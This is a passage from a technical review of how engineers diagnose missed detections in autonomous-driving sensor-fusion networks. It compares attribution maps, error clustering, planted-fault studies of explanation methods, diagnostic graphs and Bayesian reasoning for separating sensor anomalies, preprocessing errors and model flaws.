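The stored ratio limits what LMD can explain, especially for missed objects. Suppose a ReLU unit receives +2 from the camera and −3 from the radar. The sum is −1, so the unit outputs 0 and its ratio is 0. LMD multiplies both contributions by 0 and so attributes nothing to either sensor, even though the unit would have output 2 without the radar.

| Camera | Radar | Output | Camera part in LMD | Radar part in LMD | Output without radar |
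|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −2 | 1 | +3 | −2 | 3 |
| +2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | +3 | 2 | −1 | +3 | 0 |

In the first row, LMD correctly shows the radar counteracting the camera. In the second, the radar counteracts the camera more strongly, but LMD doesn't show it. In the third, the camera part is −1, although the camera alone would have produced 0.

The part of the output attributed to each sensor can also change abruptly. When the camera contributes +3.0 and the radar −2.9, the output is 0.1 and the parts equal those contributions. If the radar's contribution falls to −3.1, the output drops by only 0.1, to zero, but both parts become zero too. Two nearly identical frames can therefore produce quite different attributions, so an engineer should check several neighbouring frames before relying on one.

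LMD describes the network's calculation with all the sensors connected, so it doesn't estimate what one sensor would have produced alone. When the network detects an object, many of the units that support the detection are active, and LMD can divide their output among the sensors. When the network misses an object, the evidence may have been lost in units that switched off several layers earlier. A small camera part at a missed pedestrian's position could mean that the camera features were weak, or that lidar features switched off the units that would have passed the camera features on.

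An engineer can check for this by setting the lidar features to zero and recalculating the network's activations. If the score at the pedestrian's position rises, the lidar features were lowering it, provided that the network also works normally without lidar on other recordings. It also helps to look at negative contributions. Some of Park and colleagues' maps display only positive values, which makes detected vehicles easy to see but hides any sensor that lowered the score. Their maps with both signs are more useful for a missed object.

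### Contributions that belong to no single sensor

Park and colleagues found that the bias part alone could produce a rough picture of the vehicles in a scene, although it contains no sensor features. This is possible because the constants pass through stored ratios that depend on both the camera and radar data. The bias part therefore includes some of the interaction between the sensors, and LMD can't show how much of that interaction each sensor caused.

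Attention layers cause a further difficulty. They multiply features by each other, so if both factors contain camera and radar data, some of the product belongs to neither sensor. Suppose the first factor is 2 from the camera plus 1 from the radar, and the second is 1 from the camera plus 3 from the radar:

(2 + 1) × (1 + 3) = 12.

The camera terms multiply to 2 and the radar terms to 3. The remaining 7 comes from multiplying camera values by radar values. LMD assigns this 7 to the bias part, so in this example it attributes more than half of the result to neither sensor.

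Park and colleagues tried LMD on CRN, a radar-camera network that uses attention. When they replaced one sensor's data, that sensor's part of the output had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.16 with its original, while the other sensor's part again had a correlation of 1.00. These figures show that the camera and radar parts stay separate, but not how much of the output belonged to neither. An engineer should therefore report the size of the bias part along with the sensors' shares. If the bias part is large, saying that "the camera contributed twice as much as the radar" may describe only a small fraction of the calculation.

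The group also warns against using a camera-only network to work out what the radar contributed. If the fusion network detects a vehicle that the camera-only network misses, the radar isn't necessarily the reason, because the two networks trained on different inputs and may use the same image differently. The same caution applies to running separate camera and lidar detectors on the recording of the missed pedestrian.

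### Grouping errors by cause

Attribution explains one output at a time. With a large collection of failures, engineers can also look for groups that might share a cause.

In *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, Rabiee and Biswas (2023) trained a second network to predict the errors of a robot's perception system. The robot estimated distances from a pair of cameras, and a depth camera supplied reference distances, so nobody had to label the errors by hand. The second network learned to predict from a small image patch whether the distance estimate there was wrong, and in which direction.

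They then collected the patches for which the second network predicted an error and took its internal values for each one. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorted the patches into two groups with similar values. One group contained reflections and glare, and the other contained dark stripes at the bottom of walls. The software had no labels for these conditions, so a person had to look at the patches in each group and name what they had in common.

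The groups gave the developers two specific problems to investigate, but these were visible conditions rather than faulty components. Fixing glare could require a different lens, a different exposure setting or a better distance algorithm. Rabiee and Biswas also used only one kind of sensor and an algorithm with hand-written rules. With a fusion network, a group of "dark" images might combine night scenes, wrong exposure settings and normalization errors, because the monitor can fail to distinguish them.

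More recent monitors are better at detecting failures, but not necessarily at explaining them. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann and Holzbach, 2026) compares a detector's internal features with those of a large general-purpose vision model, and rejects the image when the two diverge. On a standard set of photos, the detector found 64.3% of people without the monitor and 84.5% of the people in images the monitor accepted, at a false positive rate of 5%. The features can diverge because the detector can't handle the image reliably or because the image is unlike those the vision model was trained on. The divergence is a useful warning in either case, but it doesn't show which model has the problem or whether a sensor caused it.

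It isn't even clear that a monitor needs the internal values. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, compared monitors that use a network's internal features with monitors that use only its outputs and the car's own state. They measured the probability that a monitor would rank a random failed frame as riskier than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

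| Task | Internal features | Outputs and, for planning, the car's state |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping lanes | 0.780 | 0.825 |
| Planning a path | 0.868 | 0.924 |

Adding the internal features to the second kind of monitor made no statistically clear improvement. Advani and colleagues studied whether a frame would fail, not why, so internal features might still help to separate causes. Anyone who groups errors by internal features should still first check whether simpler data, such as brightness, distance and speed, would produce the same groups.

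Cao and colleagues argue that explanations based on a fusion network's internals depend on its architecture and don't transfer to other networks. They searched for combinations of readable properties instead. One of their rules covers distant pedestrians with few lidar points, whom both the camera detector and the lidar detector missed 82% of the time, compared with 31% for all objects. An engineer can check a rule like this directly, but it doesn't show whether the detectors should have done better with the data they had.

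In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) searched for perception errors that made a commercial self-driving truck system crash in simulation, during merges and when other vehicles cut in. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a dataset, to sort the crashes into common types by the errors that led to them and to identify the moments that most affected the outcome. This can show an engineer which errors are dangerous and when. But the search creates the errors artificially, so engineers still need recordings from a real vehicle to find out what would cause them on the road.

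### From the sensor to the cause

Suppose an engineer adapts LMD to the centre map of the network that missed the pedestrian. The network adds up its evidence for each cell and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The pedestrian's score of 0.28 corresponds to a sum of −0.94, and the reporting threshold of 0.30 to −0.85. For comparison, the engineer also calculates an average split for pedestrians that the network detected at about the same distance:

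| | Camera part | Lidar part | Bias part | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected pedestrians | +1.80 | +1.60 | −2.50 | +0.90 | 0.71 |
| Missed pedestrian | +1.90 | −0.30 | −2.54 | −0.94 | 0.28 |

The camera contributed about as much for the missed pedestrian as it normally does for a detection. The lidar usually adds 1.60, but here it lowered the sum slightly. This is good evidence that the score was low because the lidar's usual contribution was missing, so the engineer should examine the lidar channel first.

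The table doesn't show why that support was missing, because LMD begins where the sensors' features merge, after recording, preprocessing and lidar encoding. A dirty lidar window, a ground filter that deleted the pedestrian's points, or a network trained on too few people in dark coats could each produce a lidar part of −0.30.

If the lidar part were strongly positive in a nearby cell, 1.4 metres to one side, the two sensors might have placed the same pedestrian in different cells, and the engineer would have reason to check the timestamps and the calibration. But an encoder that misplaces objects could produce the same pattern.

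A normal contribution doesn't rule out a problem with a sensor either. A camera with a wrong timestamp could add 1.90 in this cell because a different person stood there a moment earlier. Park and colleagues warn that a clear split between sensors doesn't guarantee that the network's decision was right.

Attribution can therefore show which sensor drove the output, or failed to support it, but not whether that sensor's data were defective, badly preprocessed or misread by the network. To find that out, the engineer has to trace the lidar data from the raw recording to the fusion step. In this case, the raw point cloud already has a gap where the pedestrian stood, so the points were missing before the ground filter and the encoder processed the data.

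## How well explanations identify a known fault

An attribution map for a real failure is hard to check because nobody knows the true cause in advance. Researchers can instead plant a known fault in a sound network, for example by corrupting its training labels, weights or inputs, and compute attribution maps for the damaged version. They can then measure whether these maps differ from the sound network's. They can also test whether people find the fault when they see the maps, since maps can differ measurably without helping anyone who looks at them.

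### Faults planted in image classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sorted faults by where they enter: the training data, the model or the input at test time. Their classes only partly match the three causes of a fusion failure:

| Class | Example | Cause in a fusion system | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A background that gives away the answer | Model flaw | Yes |
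| Training data | Wrong labels | Model flaw | Yes |
| Model | Weights accidentally reset to random values | Model flaw | Yes |
| Model | A layer accidentally frozen during training | Model flaw | No |
| Test time | Out-of-distribution input | Model flaw, if the specification covers the input | Yes |
| Test time | Preprocessing that differs from training | Preprocessing error | No |

A dirty lens would also be a test-time fault, because it damages the input. This scheme therefore puts sensor anomalies and preprocessing errors in the same class, although an engineer needs to tell them apart. From that class, the group tested only out-of-distribution inputs, so their results are direct evidence only about model flaws.

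The maps did best when the fault was a misleading background. Adebayo and colleagues pasted every bird in a training set onto sky and every dog onto bamboo forest. The network came to rely on the background so heavily that it classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal paired with them. The group then compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with a reference map of the background, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98.

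That reference favored the methods because it incorporated each method's own map of the empty background. Against a plain outline of the background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two, including the one that had scored 0.98, scored below 0.08. Most of the methods highlighted the background, but their scores depend heavily on the reference.

Wrong labels barely changed the explanation maps. The group flipped 10% of the training labels, then compared each mislabeled image's map with the map from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so someone looking at a map could hardly have told that the label was wrong.

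Whether the explanations revealed damaged weights depended on the explanation method. The group randomized a trained classifier's layers one after another, starting at the output. Several methods, including guided backpropagation and one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), still produced nearly the same maps after the higher layers were randomized. An engineer using one of these methods on a network with a corrupted weight file could therefore get a normal-looking map.

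To test out-of-distribution inputs, the group gave small pictures of clothing to networks trained on other images, such as handwritten digits. The gradient map from the digit network had a similarity of 0.70 to the map from a network trained on clothing, although the two networks' pixel rankings were unrelated (a correlation of 0.001). A person might not be able to tell such maps apart, even though a computer could.

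### What people did with the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most of them with machine-learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw images, predictions and maps, and rated how ready each classifier was for sale on a scale of 1 to 5.

People firmly rejected classifiers with random training labels, a reset top layer or unfamiliar breeds to classify, mainly because the predictions were wrong. For the classifier trained on misleading backgrounds, the test images had the same backgrounds as the training images. The predictions therefore didn't reveal the fault, and people had to rely on the maps. Most noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, yet some still recommended the classifier. Those who saw maps made with integrated gradients rated the faulty classifier slightly higher on average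 (3.05) than the sound one (2.81).

The group cautions that people may have relied on predictions because they could recognize the breeds themselves. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a rerun of the label-error test with a trained network in place of the people. The network could detect the fault from the predictions alone, but it was right only 50–65% of the time with saliency maps.

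Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, criticize the use of reset weights as the test fault. Resetting weights makes predictions wrong, so ordinary accuracy figures reveal the fault without any explanation. They argue that explanations are useful for networks that predict correctly for the wrong reasons, and that trials should plant faults of that kind.

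They also object that many studies show people only examples that contain the fault. They planted a fault in a text classifier that affected fewer than 3.3% of the test sentences. Someone who read 20 random explanations would have had less than an even chance of seeing an affected sentence. This matters less when diagnosing a missed pedestrian, because the engineer already knows which frame failed. But the engineer also knows that the output is wrong, so a map is useful only if it helps show why.

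### Searching for an unknown fault

The researchers in the 2020 trial knew what to look for in the maps, but an engineer usually doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore tested whether explanations could reveal a spurious correlation to someone who didn't suspect it. They trained classifiers of X-rays and dog breeds to depend on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

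They found many false alarms. In the dog-breed task, they compared maps of tagged images with a reference that highlighted only the tag:

| Attribution method | Network that relied on the tag | Network that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The fault-free network's maps matched the reference almost as well as the faulty network's, so an engineer who saw a highlighted tag could easily blame a network that had no fault. None of the methods reliably revealed when a network depended on the blur. This is discouraging for camera diagnosis because many camera faults look more like blur than like a text tag. However, the blur in this trial was a shortcut in the training data, not damage to one failed image.

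The group then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a classifier, and told only some of them about possible misleading signals. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested a ranking of the most influential training images and a method called TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined, such as "hospital tag". The table gives the median ratings, where 5 means "definitely":

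| Explanation | Sound network, not told | Sound network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious about the faulty network, but only those who used TCAV and knew about the possible signals rejected the network. TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of.

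Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these similarity scores are hard to interpret. In their check, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known signals, compared with 1.000 for ideal maps. They proposed training a classifier to recognize faulty networks from their explanations. For each of three planted signals, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on images of simple shapes and held back 30 of each for testing. The classifier correctly classified the held-back networks 72–83% of the time from heatmaps and 80–89% of the time from influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing.

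Explanations can therefore contain information about a fault that people often can't see. But the classifier learned from 140 networks that the group had already labelled as faulty or sound, and the faulty ones all had the same planted signal as the faulty networks in the test. An engineer with one failed fusion network doesn't have a set of labelled networks with the same fault to train a classifier on.

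*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to associate a small patch with one kind of animal. When it misclassified a sheep in an image without the patch, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, but the cause was visible only in the training images. The same could be true of a network that misses people in dark coats because it saw too few of them in training.

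### Studies with practitioners

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues found that practitioners looking for bugs in vision models combined visual and textual explanations in no standard order. The group called for interactive tools to guide the search. It also recommended specialized training in *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), a study of how developers handle failures before deployment.

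Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024) built an interactive tool of this sort, *iNNspector*, and evaluated its usability and usefulness with developers and data analysts. A tool can do well on both measures without leading its users to the true cause of a fault. Spinner and colleagues also note that an error in a deep network often has no definite link to its source.

A damaged image can also distort the explanation. In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) corrected heatmaps for this distortion, and people did better at their tasks with the corrected maps. An uncorrected map may therefore be least reliable when a camera fault is suspected.

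### A test on a driving system

The closest recent test is *Output Type Before Quality*, by Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues at Nvidia (2026). They altered 1,996 real driving clips in seven ways, including fog, motion blur, changed brightness and a blocked sensor, then fed the clips to a network that plans a path and writes out its reasons. They paid particular attention to silent failures, in which the end of the path moved by more than a metre but the written reasons stayed the same.

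SHAP ranked the true alteration among its top five factors in 52.9% of the silent failures analysed. In one example, a change in brightness moved the path by 32 metres, but SHAP ranked brightness eighth. The task was also easier than diagnosing a car, because SHAP explained a separate model that predicted how far the path would deviate, and that model's inputs already included the severity of each alteration. When diagnosing a car, an engineer would have to discover that the image was too bright before any method could rank brightness as a cause.

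A model trained to identify the cause from downstream signals was right 30.4% of the time, no better than the 30.8% achieved by always guessing the most common cause. A causal model linked only three of the seven alterations to the path at a strict statistical threshold, and four at the usual one. Comparing clean and altered runs, however, showed an effect for all seven. This comparison resembles a replacement test, but it shows only that an alteration matters on average, not that it caused a particular failure.

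### The trial that is missing

No published experiment appears to have deliberately introduced sensor anomalies, preprocessing errors and model flaws into a fusion network and then tested whether explanations can be used to distinguish them. The data swaps by Park and colleagues did not test whether their method helps anyone find a fault.

Much of the material for such a trial now exists. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recordings: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Each has four levels of severity, and the software labels every affected frame. The faults include broken hardware, bad weather, wrong calibration and late timestamps. Researchers would need to add errors from later preprocessing, such as wrong normalization, and flawed networks, such as one trained without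 pedestrians in dark coats.

Tests of whether people can identify a known fault from an explanation should use only frames in which the fault makes the network miss an object it would otherwise detect. They should also match the drop in score across sensor anomalies, preprocessing errors and model flaws. Otherwise, people could guess the cause from how badly the network failed. Some frames should contain two faults, and some should contain a harmless fault alongside the real cause, to test whether people blame the first fault they find.

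*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats debugging as a decision based on inputs, predictions and explanations. A fair trial would therefore measure what explanations add to inputs and predictions. One group of engineers could receive the raw data, the prepared inputs and the detections, a second group could also receive attribution maps, and a third could run replacement tests instead. Guessing among three causes would be right a third of the time. Each group would need about 170 independent diagnoses to reliably distinguish 50% accuracy from 65%. At ten diagnoses per engineer, the trial would need at least 51 engineers, about as many people as the 2020 study had.

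Researchers could also score some maps automatically by comparing them with a mask of the damaged area. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) describes software that damages camera and lidar data and records such a mask. If false lidar points produce a phantom object, a good map should highlight those points. The mask is less useful when the fault removes points, because tools such as OccAM can't assign importance to missing points.

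### What the evidence supports

Defenders of these tools can argue that such trials demand too much of them. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) treats locating a fault and explaining a failure as separate problems. On this view, an explanation only has to suggest a hypothesis for a replacement test to check. Priyadershi and colleagues defend SHAP as a screening signal that can supplement causal evidence but not replace it.

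Explanation methods have also had successes. Most of those in the 2020 trial highlighted the misleading background. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) reports that its methods found every misleading feature it considered, including static noise planted in one channel of heart recordings, though the choice of method was crucial. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) proposes a way to suggest shortcuts automatically, which could help engineers who don't know what to look for.

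The evidence best supports using attribution maps to check whether a network relies on a suspected, visible shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the maps on images that contain the suspected signal, for the class it is thought to favour. Because the maps can give false alarms, the engineer should also compute them for a network known not to use the signal, or remove the signal and see whether the prediction changes.

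Using attribution to decide which replacement test to run first is reasonable too, although the evidence for it is weaker. A wrong suggestion adds only one run, as long as the engineer then tests other possible causes. In the Nvidia trial, an engineer who tested only SHAP's top five suggestions would have missed the true cause in 47% of the silent failures analysed.

A normal-looking saliency map is not good evidence that a network is sound, since wrong labels, reset weights and unfamiliar inputs all produced such maps with at least some methods. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) similarly found that every method they analysed missed necessary information in some cases, using data whose labels followed known logical rules. Maps are also an unreliable way to judge how serious a flaw is. Tong and Kagal (2020) varied the degree of bias in image classifiers and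 found that explanations gave poor estimates of it.

Nothing in these trials supports using a map alone to decide between a sensor anomaly, a preprocessing error and a model flaw.

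## Combining the tests into a verdict

Tests of a sensor, its preprocessing and the network rarely all point to the same cause. A healthy sensor can fail a test by chance, and repairing a real fault may not fix the system if a second one remains. An engineer therefore needs a way to draw one conclusion from several imperfect results.

### Voting among detectors

When a camera detector reports a pedestrian and a lidar detector doesn't, a third detector can help show which is wrong. If a radar detector also reports the pedestrian, and at most one of the three detectors has failed, the lidar detector is wrong. But if the camera and radar detectors have both mistaken a signpost for a pedestrian, a majority vote would wrongly identify the lidar detector as the one that failed.

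*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) builds on research from the 1960s about computers whose processors check one another. To identify t faulty processors with certainty, a computer needs at least 2t + 1 processors, so three for one fault and five for two. It also needs enough checks. Suppose five processors form a ring and each checks only the next one. Processor 5 finds a fault in processor 1, and all the other checks pass. Processor 1 is faulty, but processor 2 might be too, because only processor 1 checks it and a faulty processor's checks are unreliable. This ring can identify one fault but not two.

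Votes are also less reliable when detectors tend to make the same mistakes. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes treating a situation as safe if most subsystems find no danger in it. It argues that camera and lidar errors stay roughly independent even in fog, because the camera tends to miss objects while the lidar detects objects that aren't there.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, found much less independence between neural networks on simple image-recognition tasks. Even with different training data and architectures, the networks' errors had a correlation of about 0.60. If two detectors each miss 10% of pedestrians, both miss the same pedestrian 1% of the time when their errors are independent, but 6.4% of the time when the correlation is 0.60. Giving the networks different views of the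 same 3D digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, lowered the correlation but did not remove it. The correlation may be quite different for camera and lidar detectors on a road.

### Diagnostic graphs

A diagnostic graph extends this voting to systems whose parts do different jobs. In the version Antonante and colleagues published in 2022, some nodes represent failure modes, such as "the lidar's object list has a missing or false object", and each failure mode is either active or inactive. Other nodes represent tests, and lines connect each test to the failure modes it can reveal. The graph also includes known relations, such as "if a module's output is wrong, the module has failed". The full list of test results is called the syndrome.

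Suppose a car has a camera detector, a lidar detector and a module that merges their lists. One test compares the camera list with the lidar list, and another compares the camera list with the merged list. If both tests fail, there are five possible explanations:

| Wrong lists | Number of wrong lists |
|---|---|
| Camera | 1 |
| Camera and lidar | 2 |
| Camera and merged | 2 |
| Lidar and merged | 2 |
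| All three | 3 |

The simplest algorithm chooses the smallest set of faults that explains the syndrome. It sets fᵢ to 1 if failure mode i is active and to 0 otherwise, then minimizes f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N while satisfying every test result and known relation. In this example, it would attribute the failure to the camera list.

Preferring fewer faults makes sense if faults are rare and independent. If each list is wrong 1% of the time, an error in the camera list alone is about a hundred times as likely as errors in both the lidar and merged lists. But a merged list depends on the lists it came from. Suppose dirt on the lidar window makes the lidar detector miss the pedestrian, and the merging module follows the lidar. Only the camera list then includes the pedestrian. A single false detection by the camera detector would explain this with the fewest faults, so the algorithm would wrongly diagnose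 a camera fault.

A probabilistic version uses a factor graph, which combines the prior probability of each failure mode with each test's detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose a test detects a camera fault 90% of the time and has a 5% chance of a false alarm from a healthy lidar. If only the camera is faulty, the test passes with probability 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The software learns these rates from labelled examples and looks for the most probable combination of faults. The graph can also include how the merging module depends on its inputs.

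### How many faults the tests can identify

A graph's diagnosability is the largest number of simultaneous faults that its tests can always identify unambiguously. If there are N failure modes and each test compares two of them, the diagnosability can't exceed (N − 1)/2. A diagnosability of κ also requires that each failure mode appear in at least κ tests, and that large enough groups of failure modes share tests with enough failure modes outside the group.

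Diagnosability also depends on what a test does when several of the things it checks are faulty. Antonante and colleagues calculated it for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Their graph had 16 failure modes, so the first condition alone would allow a diagnosability of 7, but the actual values were lower:

| How a comparison test behaves | Diagnosability |
|---|---|
| It always fails if anything it checks is faulty | 5 |
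| It may pass if everything it checks is faulty | 3 |
| It may pass if anything it checks is faulty | 0 |

The first assumption is too optimistic when two detectors both miss a pedestrian, because their detection lists agree and the test passes. Even a diagnosability of 3 doesn't cover this case, which has four active failure modes, one for each detector module and one for each module's output.

Every test can pass when no sensor detects an object, as happened in a simulation of a deer crossing the road. At first the radar detected the deer but the camera didn't, and the disagreement set off an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer briefly left the radar's field of view. The camera and lidar detectors both missed it, so every test passed and the alarm stopped while the deer was still there.

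### The Apollo experiment

Apollo has separate camera, lidar and radar detectors and a module that merges their results. Each produces a list of objects, which gives six pairs of lists to compare. For each pair, Antonante and colleagues tested whether the number of objects differed, whether matched objects were at least 2.5 metres apart, and whether their classes differed, making 18 tests.

They ran the tests every 0.3 seconds in simulated scenarios, including a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck and two turkeys walking into the road. The scenarios covered different times of day, rain and fog. The simulator supplied the true positions and classes. The group collected 1,650 graphs, trained the learned methods on 1,320 of them and used 165 for the final test. The table gives the percentage of failure modes that each method correctly classified as active or inactive:

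| Method | Outputs | Modules | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 96.7% | 83.0% | 93.3% |
| Smallest set of faults | 93.7% | 83.2% | 91.1% |
| Blame the less reliable module | 94.7% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| Blame everything in a failed test | 89.1% | 72.1% | 84.9% |

The third method used a designer's fixed ranking that put the radar first, followed by the merging module, the lidar and the camera. Whenever two lists disagreed, it classified the lower-ranked module as faulty. It found the faulty module slightly more often than the factor graph did, but the difference was only 17 of 660 classifications and may be due to chance, because graphs recorded 0.3 seconds apart are similar to one another. Even so, the factor graph was not clearly better than the ranking at this task.

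These accuracies may overstate how well the methods diagnose failures, because they also count inactive failure modes that a method correctly did not report. The factor graph found only 67% of the active failure modes, though 85% of those it reported were real.

This method is hard to apply to a learned fusion network because the network lacks Apollo's separate detectors, and any detectors an engineer runs on the recording may make different errors.

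The graph also didn't distinguish among the three causes of a detector's failure. It gave the camera and lidar detectors only one failure mode, an out-of-distribution input, which the group counted as active whenever the detector's output was wrong. A dirty lidar window, a wrong timestamp and a model flaw would all have received the same label.

An engineer could build a more detailed graph with separate failure modes for the lidar record, the preprocessing and the network. A test can cover a single failure mode, so the intensity test could check the lidar record and the stage-by-stage comparison could check the preprocessing. The (N − 1)/2 limit applies to tests that compare two things, so reliable tests of single parts could identify more faults than that limit allows. The network is the hardest part to test alone, because a wrong output is a model flaw only if the inputs were sound.

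### Predicting the test results for each fault

The method Han and colleagues developed at Caltech compares the actual test results with those predicted for each fault, so it doesn't need several detectors.

In one study, a simulated spacecraft used one camera to navigate around an asteroid. The hypotheses were a fast-moving scene, a damaged lens and too little visible detail. Six tests measured properties such as the number of recognizable points in the image, the number that stayed still between frames, and how much the image moved. A damaged lens increased the number of stationary points. Too little visible detail reduced the number of recognizable points but left the motion tests fairly normal, while a fast-moving scene affected both the number of recognizable points and the motion tests.

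The same fault can give different test results from different positions, so fixed thresholds can cause false alarms. To account for this, the group simulated 30 random examples of each fault at the spacecraft's current position and motion, and used them to estimate the probability of each test result. They then used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each fault after each new result.

The spacecraft could also turn to make the faults easier to distinguish. For each possible movement, the software calculated how much the predicted results differed between faults, and between each fault and normal operation. It gave more weight to the most likely faults and penalized movements that took the spacecraft too far off course.

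With severe faults, every method identified the cause within 0.4 seconds, including one with fixed thresholds. With mild faults, only the method that chose its movements succeeded in all three cases. Random movements were less effective than chosen ones. The test was small, and the predictions came from the same simulation as the faults, so they would probably be less accurate for a real camera.

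The method also assumes only one fault is present at a time. If a dirty lens and a fast-moving scene occurred together, the test results might match neither prediction. Engineers could add combinations as further hypotheses, but three possible faults already give seven hypotheses, including the three single faults.

An engineer working from a recording can't change how the car moved, but can choose the next replay test in the same way, by picking one whose result should differ between the remaining causes.

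### Probabilities for the missed pedestrian

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each cause by the likelihood of the test result under that cause, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

P(cause | result) = P(cause) × P(result | cause) / P(result).

Suppose that, before any tests, the engineer gives a sensor anomaly a probability of 0.2, a preprocessing error 0.3 and a model flaw 0.5. The first test finds unusually few lidar points on the pedestrian. The engineer then replays the recording with the reference preprocessing, but the network still misses the pedestrian. With illustrative likelihoods, the calculation is:

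| | Sensor anomaly | Preprocessing error | Model flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood of a low point count | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Probability after the point count | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Likelihood of a failed repair | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Probability after the failed repair | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

The point count makes a sensor anomaly the most likely cause. The failed repair almost rules out a preprocessing error, though the reference pipeline might contain the same error. The failed repair barely helps to distinguish a sensor anomaly from a model flaw, because in both cases the preprocessing was already correct and the repair doesn't change the network's input. A sensor anomaly was 3.2 times as likely as a model flaw before the repair and 3.0 times as likely after it.

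Restoring the missing lidar points would be a better next test, because either result would be much more informative than the failed repair. Suppose this restores the pedestrian detection 90% of the time after a sensor anomaly and 20% of the time after a preprocessing error or a model flaw. If the detection returns, the probability of a sensor anomaly rises to 0.93. If it doesn't, that probability falls to 0.26, and a model flaw becomes the leading cause at 0.69.

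The figure of 0.74 is the probability that a sensor anomaly caused the miss, assuming that there is exactly one cause and it is on the list. It is not the fraction of the miss that the anomaly explains. To allow for the possibility that a dirty window and the network's dependence on lidar caused the miss together, the engineer would need to include that combination as a separate hypothesis.

### Where the numbers could come from

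Priors could come from a manufacturer's records of missed pedestrians with a confirmed cause. But if engineers confirm the cause of sensor cases more often than others, the records will overstate how common sensor anomalies are. The choice of priors strongly affects the result. With priors of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70 instead, the same two test results would give a sensor anomaly a probability of 0.34 and a model flaw 0.63.

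Estimating the likelihoods requires experiments with known faults. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) calls this the disadvantage of existing probabilistic methods, which need a model of how each component behaves when it is faulty. The software from Possenti and colleagues could help by adding labelled faults to recordings. If dirt on the lidar makes the network miss 200 pedestrians and the point count is low for 160 of them, the likelihood is 0.8, with a 95% range of roughly 0.74 to 0.86. With only 30 missed pedestrians, the range would be about 0.66 to 0.94. In the example, the final probability of a sensor anomaly would vary only from 0.70 to 0.77 across that wider range, so the priors matter more.

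Likelihoods are harder to estimate for unusual faults. Possenti and colleagues point out that most diagnostic models learn from data dominated by bad weather, with few hardware and software faults. Engineers can simulate the missing faults, but the estimated likelihoods then depend on how severe they make them. For example, a thick film of dirt lowers the point count more often than a thin one.

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) recommends that experts decide which conditions influence which, but that the probabilities come from data, because people's own estimates are prone to bias. It also warns against reading causes directly from the data. In its illustrative example, a camera detector did better in bright scenes only because brightness was linked to the weather. Brightening the images raised the share of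 missed objects from 5.5% to 5.66%, while shifting them towards medium brightness lowered it to 5.39%.

### When tests repeat the same evidence

Multiplying likelihoods is correct only if the test results are independent once the cause is known. Suppose the engineer also runs a lidar-only detector, which finds nothing, and gives this result the same likelihoods as the low point count. Before any repair, adding this second result raises the probability of a sensor anomaly from 0.67 to 0.94. But a detector can hardly find a pedestrian who returned almost no points, so the second result adds little new evidence. If the second result always followed from the first, the probability should stay at 0.67.

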